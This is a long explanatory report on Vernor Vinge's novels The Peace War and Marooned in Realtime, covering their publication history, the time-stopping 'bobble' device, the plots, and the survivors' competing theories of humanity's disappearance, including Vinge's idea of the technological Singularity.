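# Vernor Vinge's The Peace War and Marooned in Realtime: bobbles and the disappearance of humanity

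## The two novels and the idea behind them

*The Peace War* (1984) and *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) are linked science fiction novels by the American writer Vernor Vinge. Both center on the bobble, a perfectly spherical, mirrored, impenetrable region inside which no time passes until it bursts. In the first book, a group of administrators uses bobbles to disarm and rule the world. In the second, bobbles have carried some three hundred people about fifty million years into the future. Everyone else vanished in the 23rd century, and the survivors argue about why. One possible cause is the Singularity, Vinge's term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. The rest of this report reveals the plot twists of both novels.

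Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University until 2000. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he then retired to write full time. His best-known novels came after these two. Three of them won the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on every year: *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1993, *A Deepness in the Sky* in 2000 and *Rainbows End* in 2007.

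### Publication and awards

Both novels began as serials in the magazine *Analog*, *The Peace War* from May to August 1984 and *Marooned in Realtime* in the same months of 1986. Bluejay Books published each as a book the same year. Between the two, Vinge wrote a novella, "The Ungoverned", which introduces the detective of the second novel. Jerry Pournelle and Jim Baen included it in their 1985 anthology *Far Frontiers 3*. Doubleday published the two novels in one volume, *Across Realtime*, in 1986, and Baen Books added the novella to its 1991 edition.

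*The Peace War* was a finalist for the best-novel Hugo but lost to William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, according to the Hugo Awards' *1985 Hugo Awards*. Two years later *Marooned in Realtime* lost to Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead*, according to the Hugo Awards' *1987 Hugo Awards*. The novelist Jo Walton noted in *Hugo Nominees 1987* (2011) that it came fourth. Early reviews of the book were divided. Kirkus Reviews thought it "easily Vinge's best work", while Publishers Weekly's review, *Marooned in Realtime*, judged the murder mystery a failure, largely because most of the characters were stick figures, and preferred some of the sidelights.

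*Marooned in Realtime* won the 1987 Prometheus Award, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to fiction about liberty. The same voters had preferred "No Award" to *The Peace War* in 1985. In *Advanced technology, global politics, monopoly power and a struggle for liberty*, William H. Stoddard suggests that the second book did better because its characters look back on a past in which libertarian ideas had won, whereas the first only sketches its free society, inside a world that a dictatorship controls. "The Ungoverned", which is about that victory, entered the society's Hall of Fame in 2004. Some of the politics came from the economist David Friedman, whom Vinge (1987) thanked in *Vernor Vinge's Acceptance Speech* for writing *The Machinery of Freedom*, a book arguing that private firms could supply police and courts without any state.

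### Three stories, one history

In *The Peace War*, administrators at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California turn the first bobbler, the device that makes bobbles, into a weapon. They seal up the world's armies and some of its cities, take power as the Peace Authority, and outlaw technical progress. Half a century later, the bobbler's inventor, Paul Hoehler, is living in hiding as Paul Naismith. He joins the Tinkers, the underground inventors who oppose the Authority, and they overthrow it with the help of a teenage thief who is also a mathematical genius.

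In "The Ungoverned", set some decades later, the Republic of New Mexico invades Kansas, which has no government and where people buy protection from competing companies. Wil Brierson, a policeman for one of those companies, becomes famous for helping to defeat the invasion.

In *Marooned in Realtime*, Brierson is stranded in the far future, where Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple with technology from shortly before the disappearance, are gathering the last humans into a settlement. Someone tampers with the couple's computers and leaves Marta to grow old and die alone in realtime, the ordinary time outside any bobble. Brierson investigates with Della Lu, a former Peace Authority agent who has since explored the galaxy alone. He exposes the murderer and a second saboteur, but only after a battle kills about half of the remaining people.

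Vinge scattered the dates of this history across the three stories. In order, they run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Scientists at Livermore build the first bobbler; the Peace Authority uses it to seize power |
| 1997–2048 | The Authority bans technical progress; the Tinkers carry on in secret |
| 2048 | Early bobbles begin to burst, after roughly fifty years; the Tinkers revolt and win |
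| Some decades after 2048 | Stateless societies cover much of North America; New Mexico's invasion of Kansas fails ("The Ungoverned") |
| Early 23rd century | Technology accelerates steeply |
| Later in the 23rd century | Everyone outside a bobble disappears, an event that some survivors call the Extinction |
| About 50 million years later | The Korolevs' settlement, Marta's murder and Brierson's investigation |

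The 23rd-century entries are vague because the survivors know little about the period, since all of them were in stasis or far from Earth when humanity disappeared. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay by Ramshackle Vampire, dates the survivors' first emergence to after 2250, when the cities were already empty and in ruins. It also gives an example of how fast things were changing. Early in the century, a group of slightly enhanced people learns to distil antimatter directly from the sun, and two years later a slightly more enhanced group finds the project boring.

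### The story nobody could write

The idea behind that detail is older than either novel. In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link from mind to computer. His subject was intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence by technical means rather than building a separate machine intelligence. He told the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull apart from a preliminary experiment on a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee instead. Vinge recalled this in his note to "Bookworm, Run!" in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), where he admitted that she had a point. In the story, a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons is linked by mistake to the US government's entire store of files and uses what he learns to escape from an underground base in Michigan. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought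 the story and ran it in 1966. Vinge planned to go on from there to "the important story, the one with a human hero".

Vinge never did, and he explained why in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. The online article *Vinge's Law* reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that he had once tried "something similar" and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

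Retellings differ slightly from Vinge's account. *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025) says Vinge proposed a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", and in Ramshackle Vampire's version Campbell rejects the original story about the enhanced man. By Vinge's own account, the sequel never existed, and the rejected manuscript only resembled it. Vinge was also recalling events from long before, since Campbell died in 1971. The two sentences he quoted from Campbell contain no argument. Vinge and later writers inferred the reasoning usually given with the anecdote, that an author cannot portray a mind better than the author's own, although it is hard to see what else Campbell could have meant.

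A human author has no trouble writing a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, because the result is somewhere near a bright, frightened child, but to write a human amplified by the same amount, the author has to supply thoughts that no human has had. Vinge's practical advice was "Keep your supermen offstage", or else to show them as children, in disguise, or after they have gone senile, an option he credited to a television comedy.

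Campbell's verdict is too strong if taken literally. Vinge did not treat it as binding, since the heroine of his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), is far more intelligent than anyone around her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whose views appear in *Vinge's Law*, lists several ways an author can cheat. The author can plant the means of a solution chapters before the character appears to improvise it, choose only puzzles the character is able to solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. The science fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds what took the author months. These tricks make a character quicker or luckier than the author, but they don't give the author access to an idea that is beyond human beings altogether, and Yudkowsky grants that they have limits.

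The blogger at Classics of Science Fiction objects more bluntly, calling Campbell's position silly because Campbell had been printing stories about space travel and atomic bombs long before either existed. This seems to miss the point, since human minds designed rockets and bombs, so a human writer could think them through ahead of time. The same blogger has a better argument in Ed Yong's book *An Immense World*, which describes how animals with very different senses perceive their surroundings, although nobody knows what it is like to be one of them. A writer can describe a mind from outside without sharing it. But Yong is a human writing about other animals, while Campbell's problem is how a human could write about a mind more intelligent than any human's.

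### The Singularity before *Marooned in Realtime*

So far the problem concerns a single character, but it becomes a problem about history once such minds are running things. Vinge made this broader point publicly in 1982, on a panel with fellow science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He said that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, but that what followed superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled that the word "singularity" occurred to him while he was speaking, by analogy with a black hole, from which an outside observer can get only a few kinds of information.

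He published the idea in January 1983, in a guest column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, Vinge calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* lists no earlier printed example of the word in this sense. Vinge begins the column's argument by predicting that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When that happens, he writes, human history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole, and the world "will pass far beyond our understanding".

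The definition includes a cause and an effect, and the cause distinguishes it from ordinary talk about accelerating change. Vinge acknowledged that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" decades earlier, but von Neumann was thinking of technical progress so advanced that its outcome became unknowable. For Vinge, the fundamental cause was that technology would make something smarter than its makers. He also credited the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and claimed little for himself beyond the name.

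The Singularity's effects must be incomprehensible to present-day humans, not just surprising. Vinge's standard illustration was Mark Twain. He told Lightspeed that if a time machine brought Twain to the 21st century, Twain would catch up within a day or two, because the consequences of new inventions are unexpected but still comprehensible. No amount of explaining would let a goldfish catch up, and after the Singularity present-day humans are in the goldfish's position.

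The Singularity is therefore unintelligible only from certain points of view. A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics accepted all of his predictions except that the future would be unintelligible. The friend argued that it would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and added that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who amplified their own intelligence would understand the new world, and thought that only those who stayed as they were would not. This matters for *Marooned in Realtime* because its characters left the curve at different points, some of them only a few years before humanity disappeared.

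This idea limited the futures Vinge could write about. He liked rigorous, scientifically plausible science fiction, and he also liked stories on the enormous scale of Olaf Stapledon, the British author of *Star Maker*. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke of the magazine *Strange Horizons* in 2003 that the two tastes conflicted, because interstellar empires now seemed likely to arise only after humans were no longer in charge. He put it more harshly in the *Omni* column, writing that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible and that for a story set more than a century ahead "one needs a nuclear war in between", with enough recovery afterwards to keep the world intelligible.

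*The Peace War*, which began to appear sixteen months after the column, seems to apply a milder version of the column's recipe. The Peace Authority, rather than a nuclear war, holds back progress. It forbids research for fifty years, which keeps the world of 2048 at a level that a reader in 1984 could follow. But the Tinkers win, and with nobody left to suppress research, progress resumes. By Vinge's reasoning, it should before long reach something he could not describe.

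Walton, in *Murder in deep time* (2009), calls *Marooned in Realtime* the book that introduces the idea of the Singularity, but the column appeared in print more than three years earlier. The novel's contribution was to let progress run to its end this time and keep the result offstage, as Vinge had advised, by moving the characters past it. Vinge needed a way to get people of ordinary intelligence across the 23rd century without their seeing what happened in it, and the bobble from the earlier book already suited that purpose.

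## How bobbles work and what people do with them

Nothing can scratch, dent or stain the mirrored surface of a bobble. At the start of *Marooned in Realtime*, about a hundred members of the Peace Authority are in a bobble forty kilometers under Cambodia, where fifty million years of continental drift have carried it down to the edge of the magma. The Korolevs melt a path to the surface with a series of hundred-megaton bombs, releasing more energy within seconds than all of humanity's wars combined. Three days later the bobble sits unmarked in a lake of cooling lava. No ash has stuck to it, and it reflects the landscape so well that it is almost invisible.

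The bobble floats up through the molten rock because a bobble has the same weight and mass as its contents, as Jeapes explains in *Bobbles*. A sphere full of people, rooms and air is lighter than the same volume of magma. Gravity therefore acts on a bobble even though nothing else gets through, and both novels depend on this exception. Without it, a bobble would drift in a straight line while the Earth turned and moved along its orbit, and its occupants would come out in empty space.

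Bobbles can be enormous. Early in *Der Friedenskrieg* (2019), the German edition of *The Peace War*, a teenage runaway looks out at the one covering Vandenberg, an air force base on the Californian coast. It is a silver dome at least twenty kilometers in size. In the English extract on Worlds Without End's *The Peace War*, shoppers in the nearby town of Santa Ynez enjoy "double sunlight", with one sun in the sky and a second reflected in the dome. The stalls sell local bananas and cacao, while the apples come from farther away. The tropical crops probably grow there because the largest bobbles create their own weather and have turned dry country into rainforest, as BigEnk (2025) writes in *The Peace War*, a reader's review on the same site.

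The first bobbler cannot make a bobble smaller than a house, and it needs a great deal of power. BigEnk gives the energy in gigajoules. One gigajoule is only about the energy in thirty liters of gasoline, so the hard part is presumably delivering the energy all at once and at a distance. Later bobblers need far less power and can make bobbles of any size.

Because time stops inside, the occupants don't age, move or notice anything. The bobbler fixes the duration when it makes the bobble, and nothing can change it afterward. The first bobbler's operators can't control the duration, which turns out to be roughly fifty years, but later operators can choose it. When the time is up, the bobble bursts and its contents carry on from the instant they left off, in whatever surroundings they now have. The Korolevs go to so much trouble in Cambodia because the magma would immediately kill everyone in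 the bobble if it burst forty kilometers down.

### Earlier stasis fields and the physical objection

The stasis field predates Vinge. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stasis Field* traces it to Robert Heinlein's *Beyond This Horizon*, serialized in a magazine in 1942. Larry Niven added the mirrored surface in *World of Ptavvs* (1966), arguing that such a field would have to be impenetrable and perfectly reflective. Light needs time to enter an object and be absorbed, so if no time passes inside, it can only bounce off. In *Ringworld* (1970), Niven turned the idea into a weapon, a very fine wire that a stasis field makes stiff enough to cut through almost anything.

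Bobbles have both of Niven's properties, but their fixed duration makes them much less convenient than some earlier fields. In Robert Sheckley's story "A Ticket to Tranai" (1955), husbands keep their wives in stasis whenever they have no use for them, and the wives insist on this because they stay young and can expect to become rich widows. Bobbles wouldn't suit this arrangement, because a husband who changed his mind would have to wait for the bobble to burst. Most of the problems in Vinge's two novels arise because nobody can open a bobble early.

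smcleish (2001), in *Across Realtime*, a blog review of both novels, calls bobbles "basically unexplained plot devices" and suspects that they are physically impossible. The argument rests on quantum tunnelling, in which a particle has a small chance of getting through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. If a few particles leaked through a bobble's surface, they would connect the inside with the outside, so heat could flow between them and time would have to pass inside.

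This seems right about any barrier that physicists can describe as a real object, since all of those have finite strength. The impossible part of a bobble is its wall, which would have to be infinitely strong, and Vinge offers no way of making it. A one-way trip into the future breaks no physical law. According to relativity, a traveler who flies fast enough and returns will have aged less than the people who stayed at home.

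The plots need people who stop aging, whom nobody can see or reach, and who cannot go back in time, but they don't need the bobble's wall to be physically possible. The Alexandrian, a blog that reviews both novels, admires Vinge for starting with a few simple properties and rigorously working out their consequences. That rigor is probably a fairer test of an invented device than whether a physicist could build it. Bobbles do well on this test because their rules stay the same throughout, and the characters who get into trouble with them have usually misunderstood one.

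### What the Peace Authority gets wrong

For fifty years the Peace Authority misunderstands its own weapon. Switzer (2014), in *The Peace War*, quotes the novel's official theory that bobbles are "partitions" that divide their inside and outside "into distinct universes". In an example from the same passage, a bobble closed around a nuclear missile over the Arctic, kept falling, and came down near the missile's target at Tucson, Arizona. The theory holds that the warhead exploded harmlessly in a universe of its own. By the same reasoning, people in a bobble use up their air and die.

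| | What the Authority believes | What the Tinkers discover |
|---|---|---|
| What a bobble is | A wall between two universes | A region where time has stopped |
| How long it lasts | Forever | About fifty years at first; later, as long as the operator chooses |
| What happens to people inside | They suffocate | They come out unharmed and notice no delay |
| What happens to a warhead inside | It has already exploded | It has not exploded yet |

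Until a bobble bursts, it is hard to tell from outside which theory is correct, because both predict an opaque mirror that falls like an ordinary object. The Authority might have learned more by experimenting, but its leaders were administrators, and Jeapes remarks that they never looked very closely at their new toy. Their mistake is dangerous because every army the Authority thought it had destroyed in 1997 is due back, with its weapons, at around the same time.

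### The Peace War

The novel begins with Allison Parker, an American air force officer, on a hurriedly arranged reconnaissance flight in a spaceplane. Detectors run from the Livermore laboratory have registered "detonations", and American generals suspect the Soviet Union of planning an attack. Parker's instruments show no sign of an attack. On her own initiative she scans Livermore, where she finds a reactor missing from the official lists and, nearby, underground spheres that her probes cannot penetrate. Paul Hoehler, a Livermore scientist she has been seeing, had told her that his superiors were up to something. Before she can land and report, a bobble closes around the plane.

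Hoehler invented the bobble, and his superiors used it to seize power. The false detonation reports came from a detector in the same project, so the administrators may have manufactured the crisis. According to The Alexandrian's summary, they start the world war that they then stop. Bobbles cut armies off from their commanders and from each other, and the fighting soon ends. Plagues then kill billions. BigEnk leaves open whether the Authority or a group of rebel biochemists released them, and the characters of the second novel are still unsure fifty million years later. By 2048, Californians consider a county of seven thousand people prosperous.

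According to The Alexandrian, the Authority's founders opposed technical progress because they sincerely believed that the arms race would destroy humanity and that new technology would always feed it. They also had a selfish reason, since their rule depended on being the only people with a bobbler. Hoehler, who had invented the bobbler, had escaped and could invent it again, as could anyone else with enough knowledge of physics and enough power. The Authority could bobble a hostile laboratory, but only after finding it, and nobody could predict which line of research would lead to a second bobbler or to a weapon that struck before the Authority could respond. A ban on bobblers alone would have come too late, because by the time there was something to confiscate, its owner could fight back.

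Reviewers disagree about what the ban covered. BigEnk says it covered all research and manufacturing, whereas Kirkus Reviews (1984) mentions only high-energy devices and biology. The novel's early chapters fit the narrower version better, because the Authority keeps energy for itself but mostly leaves electronics alone. The Tinkers sell electronic games and holographic displays at a shopping center, under the protection of a private police company. Their customers arrive by horse and wagon, while the Authority's diesel trucks carry liquefied gas along the highway below.

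Hoehler, who now calls himself Paul Naismith, has spent decades exploiting this gap. One local policeman considers him the best designer of algorithms in North America and perhaps in the world. The town's video links work only because Naismith has sold the Tinkers ways to compress the signal. The Tinkers worry that he will die without a successor, until he meets Wili Wáchendon, the runaway who was so impressed by the Vandenberg dome. Wili has just won an arcade game by steering a spaceship to its destination on almost no fuel, using the gravity of the sun and then another planet. Nobody present had seen a player do this without a computer's help. Wili stabs a policeman in the arm shortly afterwards, but Naismith still takes him on as an apprentice. Wili later learns to link his mind with computers, a modest version of the intelligence amplification that Vinge had wanted to write about when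 he was a teenager, and uses this ability to tamper with the Authority's communications.

Then the bobble around the spaceplane bursts. For Parker, no time has passed since 1997, but the man she was seeing is now old. The people in bobbles have been in stasis and have not suffocated, which Stoddard calls the great revelation of the novel. The Tinkers also learn from this that the Authority's victories are temporary. Naismith and Wili build a bobbler that runs on little power, makes bobbles of any size and lets them choose how long each one lasts.

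The Authority's bobbler, once its advantage, now makes it vulnerable because it depends on a large, fixed power supply, while the Tinkers are scattered and have mobile equipment. The Tinkers succeed in putting a bobble around the Authority's generators, which cuts off power to its main weapon. The Authority's research ban had failed partly because it watched for reactors and germs, while the threat came from mathematics and small computers. Its distrust of research probably also limited its own work, so it still relied on a large, power-hungry machine when it went to war in 2048.

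About a hundred of the losers tried to escape the same way, bobbling themselves in 2048 at a secret base under Cambodia for what they meant to be fifty years. One of their old enemies claims that they planned to emerge around 2100 and kill most of the survivors. Someone got the duration wrong, and no one could correct it afterwards. The Korolevs dig the group out at the start of *Marooned in Realtime*.

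### From weapon to household tool

Once anyone could buy a bobbler and set its timer, people found many uses for it. They could use a bobble as a weapon by enclosing an enemy or as a shield by enclosing themselves, although whoever is inside can do nothing until it bursts. Bobbles are also ideal for storage. Jeapes mentions farmers who sow whenever they like and keep the crop in stasis until the weather suits it. For very long stays, location also matters, and one character recommends the rock of eastern Canada as almost as safe as a comet's orbit.

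Spacecraft crews use bobbles to survive propulsion by nuclear explosions. Once a ship is in orbit, its crew sets off a nuclear explosion behind it and bobbles the ship before the blast arrives. The explosion pushes the sphere as it would push anything else of that mass, but the crew cannot be crushed because no time passes for them. When the bobble bursts, the ship is moving faster and they can repeat the process. In real designs for ships driven by nuclear explosions, one of the main problems was protecting the passengers from the shock. A bobble solves that problem and also spares them the boredom of the voyage.

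Others jump into the future for what they hope to find there. The brothers Rohan and Dilip Dasgupta expected to skip a few centuries while their investments grew, but they came out in 2465, when nobody was left to pay them. The president of New Mexico and his followers jumped five hundred years ahead because his pride was wounded. According to *Put government in a museum* (Varga, 1987), his state was the last one with a government, and it survived as an amusement park where tourists came to pay taxes, vote and watch a real Congress.

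Criminals and courts use bobbles too. A thief whom Wil Brierson was investigating panicked and bobbled him for ten thousand years, permanently separating him from his wife and children. According to smcleish, the court punished the thief by bobbling him for the same length of time and leaving him beside Brierson with an account of the crime, so that Brierson could take whatever revenge he liked. But the Korolevs found the thief and gave him a new identity, because they could not spare anyone.

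The high-techs in the second novel have become casual about bobbling. The Korolevs built a castle, left it to the rain and moss for five hundred years, and then had robots hide their machinery in the picturesque ruins. Stoddard recalls a young-looking woman complaining that she is not allowed to bobble. She feels trapped in a world where the coastlines and the animals never change.

### Low-techs and high-techs

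After humanity disappeared, travelers had only what they had taken with them, so their positions in the far future depended on when they left and how well they had packed. Some who emerged soon after the disappearance had brought nothing, and they starved or lived miserably for a few years in the ruins. The low-techs, such as the New Mexicans, were better equipped and could go back into stasis to look for a revived civilization further in the future. They didn't find one, and they couldn't stay in realtime for long either, because they couldn't produce medicines, grow enough food or repair their machines.

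The high-techs left toward the end of the 22nd century, when one person could own more than an entire nation had in the 20th. Most of them went for the adventure. Their decisive advantage was being able to repair or rebuild nearly everything they had brought except their most advanced tools. They control their machines by thought, through headbands, and their medicine keeps them from dying of old age. Technology was advancing so quickly that even high-techs who left a few years apart are noticeably unequal in what they have. They have used their wealth to collect stranded low-techs from across the ages, who are grateful but have little say in what happens next. After the explosions in Cambodia cover the settlement in ash, the low-techs spend two days clearing it with shovels, until the daughter of a high-tech family offers to have robots finish the job so that the low-techs can come to a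 party.

The groups also differ in how much of the intervening time they have lived through. Della Lu has lived for about 9,000 of the 50 million years, or roughly one year in every 5,600, which is still longer than written history. Rohan Dasgupta has crossed the same 50 million years but lived through very little of them. At the party, an archaeologist reminds him of an interview that took place around the year 10,000, which Dasgupta remembers as a few weeks ago. Yelén Korolev rightly tells the settlers that nearly all of them were children within the same two hundred years, but the time they have had to change since then ranges from almost none to thousands of years.

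### How Marta Korolev is left behind

Yelén wants the hundred people from Cambodia because her settlement is too small to last. Jeapes counts about six hundred survivors, but in the novel fewer than two hundred people live there, and Yelén calculates that another hundred would make the colony just large enough. The Cambodia group's bobble now rests safely on the surface, but nobody knows exactly when it will burst. Kirkus Reviews puts the wait at up to a hundred thousand years, while Yelén expects it to burst within the next few thousand. The Korolevs therefore plan to bobble the entire settlement and meet the newcomers when they emerge. Their computers are due to bobble it automatically on the night of the party.

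Somebody has tampered with the computers, so everyone goes into stasis except Marta, who remains in realtime without access to advanced technology. The saboteur has also made the jump much longer than the Korolevs intended, so nobody will come out in time to find her.

Marta cannot wake the others, because nothing she does can affect the inside of a bobble or make it burst sooner. She has no bobbler, so she cannot follow them. She cannot wait for them either, because she ages without the 22nd-century medicine that kept her young. She lives alone on the planet for some forty years, with time to think about who stranded her, and then dies. The killer has murdered her without touching her. When Yelén comes out, only a few hours have passed for her since the party, but Marta has been dead for decades. Bobbles carry people only forward in time, so not even the most powerful high-tech on Earth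 can go back to save her.

Marta spends part of that time writing a diary. In *Murder in deep time*, Walton calls it fascinating and tragic, and says it makes the novel so re-readable. Every other survivor reached the far future by skipping nearly all of the time in between, while the diary describes living through it a day at a time. It also contains the key to who marooned her.

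## The disappearance of humanity and the survivors' theories

Yelén Korolev gives the murder inquiry to Wil Brierson because he is the only person alive who has solved crimes for a living. Many of the settlers expect too much of him. After Wil vanished, his son made him the hero of a series of books, and people born later think he was a great detective. Walton points out in *Murder in deep time* that he never was. Only a high-tech could have tampered with the Korolevs' computers, which leaves seven suspects, and Wil counts Yelén among them.

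He interviews the high-techs about Marta and asks each one why the human race vanished. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English, calls the two problems linked "locked-room" mysteries, after detective stories in which a crime takes place somewhere nobody could have entered or left. In the case of the disappearance, the room is a planet. The two questions belong together because a suspect's view of the disappearance may also be a motive. Someone who thinks that civilization destroyed itself, for instance, may not want the Korolevs to start another one.

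### What the survivors found

None of the survivors saw humanity disappear. Rohan and Dilip Dasgupta, typical of the early arrivals, came out of stasis in 2465 and found their home city of Delhi in ruins. Many buildings had completely collapsed, but there was no trace of nuclear or laser weapons. Rohan reckons the disappearance cannot have happened much more than two centuries earlier, which puts it around 2250 at the earliest.

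Other cities looked different. Juan Chanson, a high-tech archaeologist, has pictures showing a crater fifty kilometers wide at Los Angeles and a large lake at Beijing. He says the right instruments can still detect the nuclear explosions fifty million years later. But a crater doesn't show who attacked or whether anyone still lived in the city when it was hit. Delhi looks like a place people simply left, since two centuries without repairs would bring down many buildings.

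Most of the people who came out soon after the disappearance had no equipment for studying what they saw, so the best evidence from that time is their testimony. Chanson has spent centuries tracking them down and interviewing them. Written sources are even scarcer, because people in the 23rd century kept their records in enormous databanks, and the storage media became unreadable within decades without maintenance. According to Chanson, the survivors have fewer documents from that period than historians had from the Maya.

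### The last people to leave

Because the high-techs left at different times, their memories together give a rough record of the last decades, mostly of technology advancing faster and faster. One reader commenting on Walton's essay recalls two couples in the novel, but warns that the details may be off. The first couple expected a catastrophe and spent their life savings on the best equipment available. The second left a few months later with the sort of supplies people bought for a weekend's camping, which were far better than the first couple's.

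According to a reader's review on Goodreads, Tunç Blumenthal was the last to go, in 2210. He worked for a small family firm that manufactured antimatter at the sun, by the kiloton. If a kiloton here means a thousand metric tons, combining that much antimatter with an equal mass of ordinary matter would release roughly as much energy as the world now uses in three hundred years. Ramshackle Vampire adds that the people behind the antimatter project also had the means to build a time machine, and that a slightly more intelligent group found the project boring two years later.

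Blumenthal should therefore be the best witness, but Henry Troup, another commenter on *Murder in deep time*, recalls that Blumenthal couldn't make sense of Earth on his last visit. Blumenthal wasn't sure whether the apparent signs of nuclear war were really part of an enormous survival game. If his doubt is justified, the craters are poor evidence of a war.

The record also ends with Blumenthal's departure, at least some forty years before the disappearance, and none of the survivors saw any of those years. Two years had been enough to make the greatest engineering project in history look dull, so what the last witnesses remember may have had little to do with the disappearance.

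### Invasion, war and other disasters

Chanson is certain that aliens invaded and exterminated humanity. Besides the craters, he relies on his reconstructions of graffiti about an invasion, found at Norcross, and on a punched strip of vanadium that another traveler, W. W. Sánchez, found on Charon, Pluto's largest moon. He calls these the death cries of the human race. He says that anyone who studies them properly will see a massive attack on a population that was somehow helpless, along with signs that the attackers came from outside.

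The word "somehow" leaves out an explanation the theory needs. People who could manufacture antimatter at the sun should have been harder to kill than any humans before them, and Chanson doesn't explain what made them helpless. Delhi, which had no traces of weapons, doesn't fit the theory well either. When Rohan Dasgupta brings it up at the party before Marta's marooning, Chanson agrees about the facts but replies that Rohan saw only a small part of the picture. He is right that one city can't rule out an attack on others, but his reply doesn't explain what happened to Delhi's people.

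The invaders' later behavior is just as puzzling. A woman at the party asks what became of them and worries that the survivors are easy targets. Chanson is delighted by the question, because he wants a permanent watch on the edge of the solar system. Nobody has come in fifty million years, though an enemy determined to kill the survivors could have waited beside each bobble until it burst. The Korolevs have also just set off enough bombs to reveal their presence to anyone nearby. Chanson has made this speech so often that Wil drifts off toward the dance floor while Chanson is still talking. Wil finds the subject depressing and thinks that discussing it at a party is like discussing theology.

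The skeptics' main alternative is that humanity killed itself in the great war that people had feared since the 20th century. When Chanson mentions this view, he looks at the artist Monica Raines, hoping for an argument, but she only gives him a sour smile. Vinge describes her as someone who thinks people are no good, so she sees no mystery in their disappearance. The Goodreads reviewer describes a nature-loving artist who may want all humans exterminated, presumably Raines, so she is a suspect partly because of her philosophy.

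The war theory explains Los Angeles and Beijing without aliens, but like Chanson's theory, it has trouble explaining Delhi. Fantasy Cafe's *Guest Review of Marooned in Realtime* (2009) mentions that people lived throughout the solar system by the 23rd century. A war would have had to kill all of them, including anyone who was hiding or had taken no side. Raines may not feel the need to explain this, because she already had a low opinion of humanity and took the craters as confirmation.

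Stephens lists ecological collapse among the theories in the novel but doesn't connect it with a particular character. This theory is even weaker. A collapse on Earth wouldn't have killed people on other worlds, and it should have been under way by the time the last high-techs left, but they remember a civilization whose powers were growing faster every year.

Another theory is religious. According to the Goodreads review, one man, perhaps with a few followers, believes that everyone else was taken to heaven in the Rapture at the Second Coming of Christ, and he expects another chance. His belief explains how people could have vanished from everywhere at once, but it doesn't explain the craters, and no ruin an archaeologist dug up could count against it. The prospect of another chance is also consoling for him, since he missed the Rapture by being in a bobble.

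### The argument for a Singularity

The survivors can hardly name humanity's disappearance without taking a side. Tammy Robinson, the seventeen-year-old daughter of a high-tech family, tells Wil that she was born about ten million years after "the Singularity", then corrects herself for his benefit and uses Chanson's name for it, "the Extinction".

Ramshackle Vampire attributes the Singularity theory to Blumenthal and Della Lu. Unlike the others it begins with the decades before the disappearance and pays little attention to the ruins. Stephens quotes the speech in which the novel makes the case. Its steps are roughly these:

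1. For two thousand years, almost every measure of progress grew exponentially. From the 19th century on, people who extrapolated the trends got results that seemed absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the 20th century and men on the moon soon after, and the results came true.
2. By 2200, people could increase human intelligence itself, and all progress depends on intelligence.
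3. By about 2250, they could therefore achieve "any goal you can state objectively, without internal contradictions".
4. Fifty years later they would still have had goals, but not goals that the survivors could understand.
5. It is therefore absurd to call that time the Extinction. It was a Singularity, where extrapolation fails and the models needed to replace it are beyond the survivors' intelligence.

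The high-techs can vouch for the second step because they lived with some of the results. The third is much weaker, and the speaker calls it "my guess". It depends on the curve continuing to steepen for another forty years after the last witness left. The fourth follows fairly naturally, since one group of amplified humans had already lost interest in what another was doing.

The earlier steps don't fully support the conclusion. If people became incomprehensible, they might have left the solar system or changed into something the survivors can't detect, but they might also have stayed and done incomprehensible things. They might even have destroyed themselves by accident, with tools nobody in the settlement could recognize. The argument gives a good reason not to assume that humanity died out just because the planet is empty, but it doesn't establish that humanity survived.

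Still, this theory fits the odd mixture of evidence better than its rivals do. People with other plans could have abandoned Delhi. Los Angeles might have been a battlefield, a game, or something the survivors have no word for. But the theory would fit almost any other set of ruins equally well, so the ruins can do little to confirm it.

Temperament also plays a part here, though less obviously than with Chanson or Raines. Blumenthal lived closer to the end than anyone else and spent his last years in that era among people who were leaving him behind, so he would find it natural to suppose that they kept going. The low-techs remember a world in which civilizations usually ended in disaster.

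### What Della Lu found among the stars

Lu reports from her long, solitary travels through the galaxy that intelligent life is extremely rare. In fifty million years she found traces of only two other civilizations, both long gone. Both seem to have vanished much as humanity did, but she found no proof of the cause in either case.

This bears on the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is so old and enormous that other intelligent species should have spread through it by now, or at least become noticeable, yet astronomers see no sign of them. Lu's travels suggest that such species seldom arise and that those that do don't stay visible for long. If each of them reaches a Singularity soon after it learns to build starships, the sky will look empty even though none of them has died out.

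Some writers take this idea seriously outside fiction, under the name of the transcension hypothesis. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* describes it as the theory that technology has changed any civilizations older than ours so much that we wouldn't recognize them in conventional searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. It contrasts this with the gloomier possibility that they destroyed themselves or each other.

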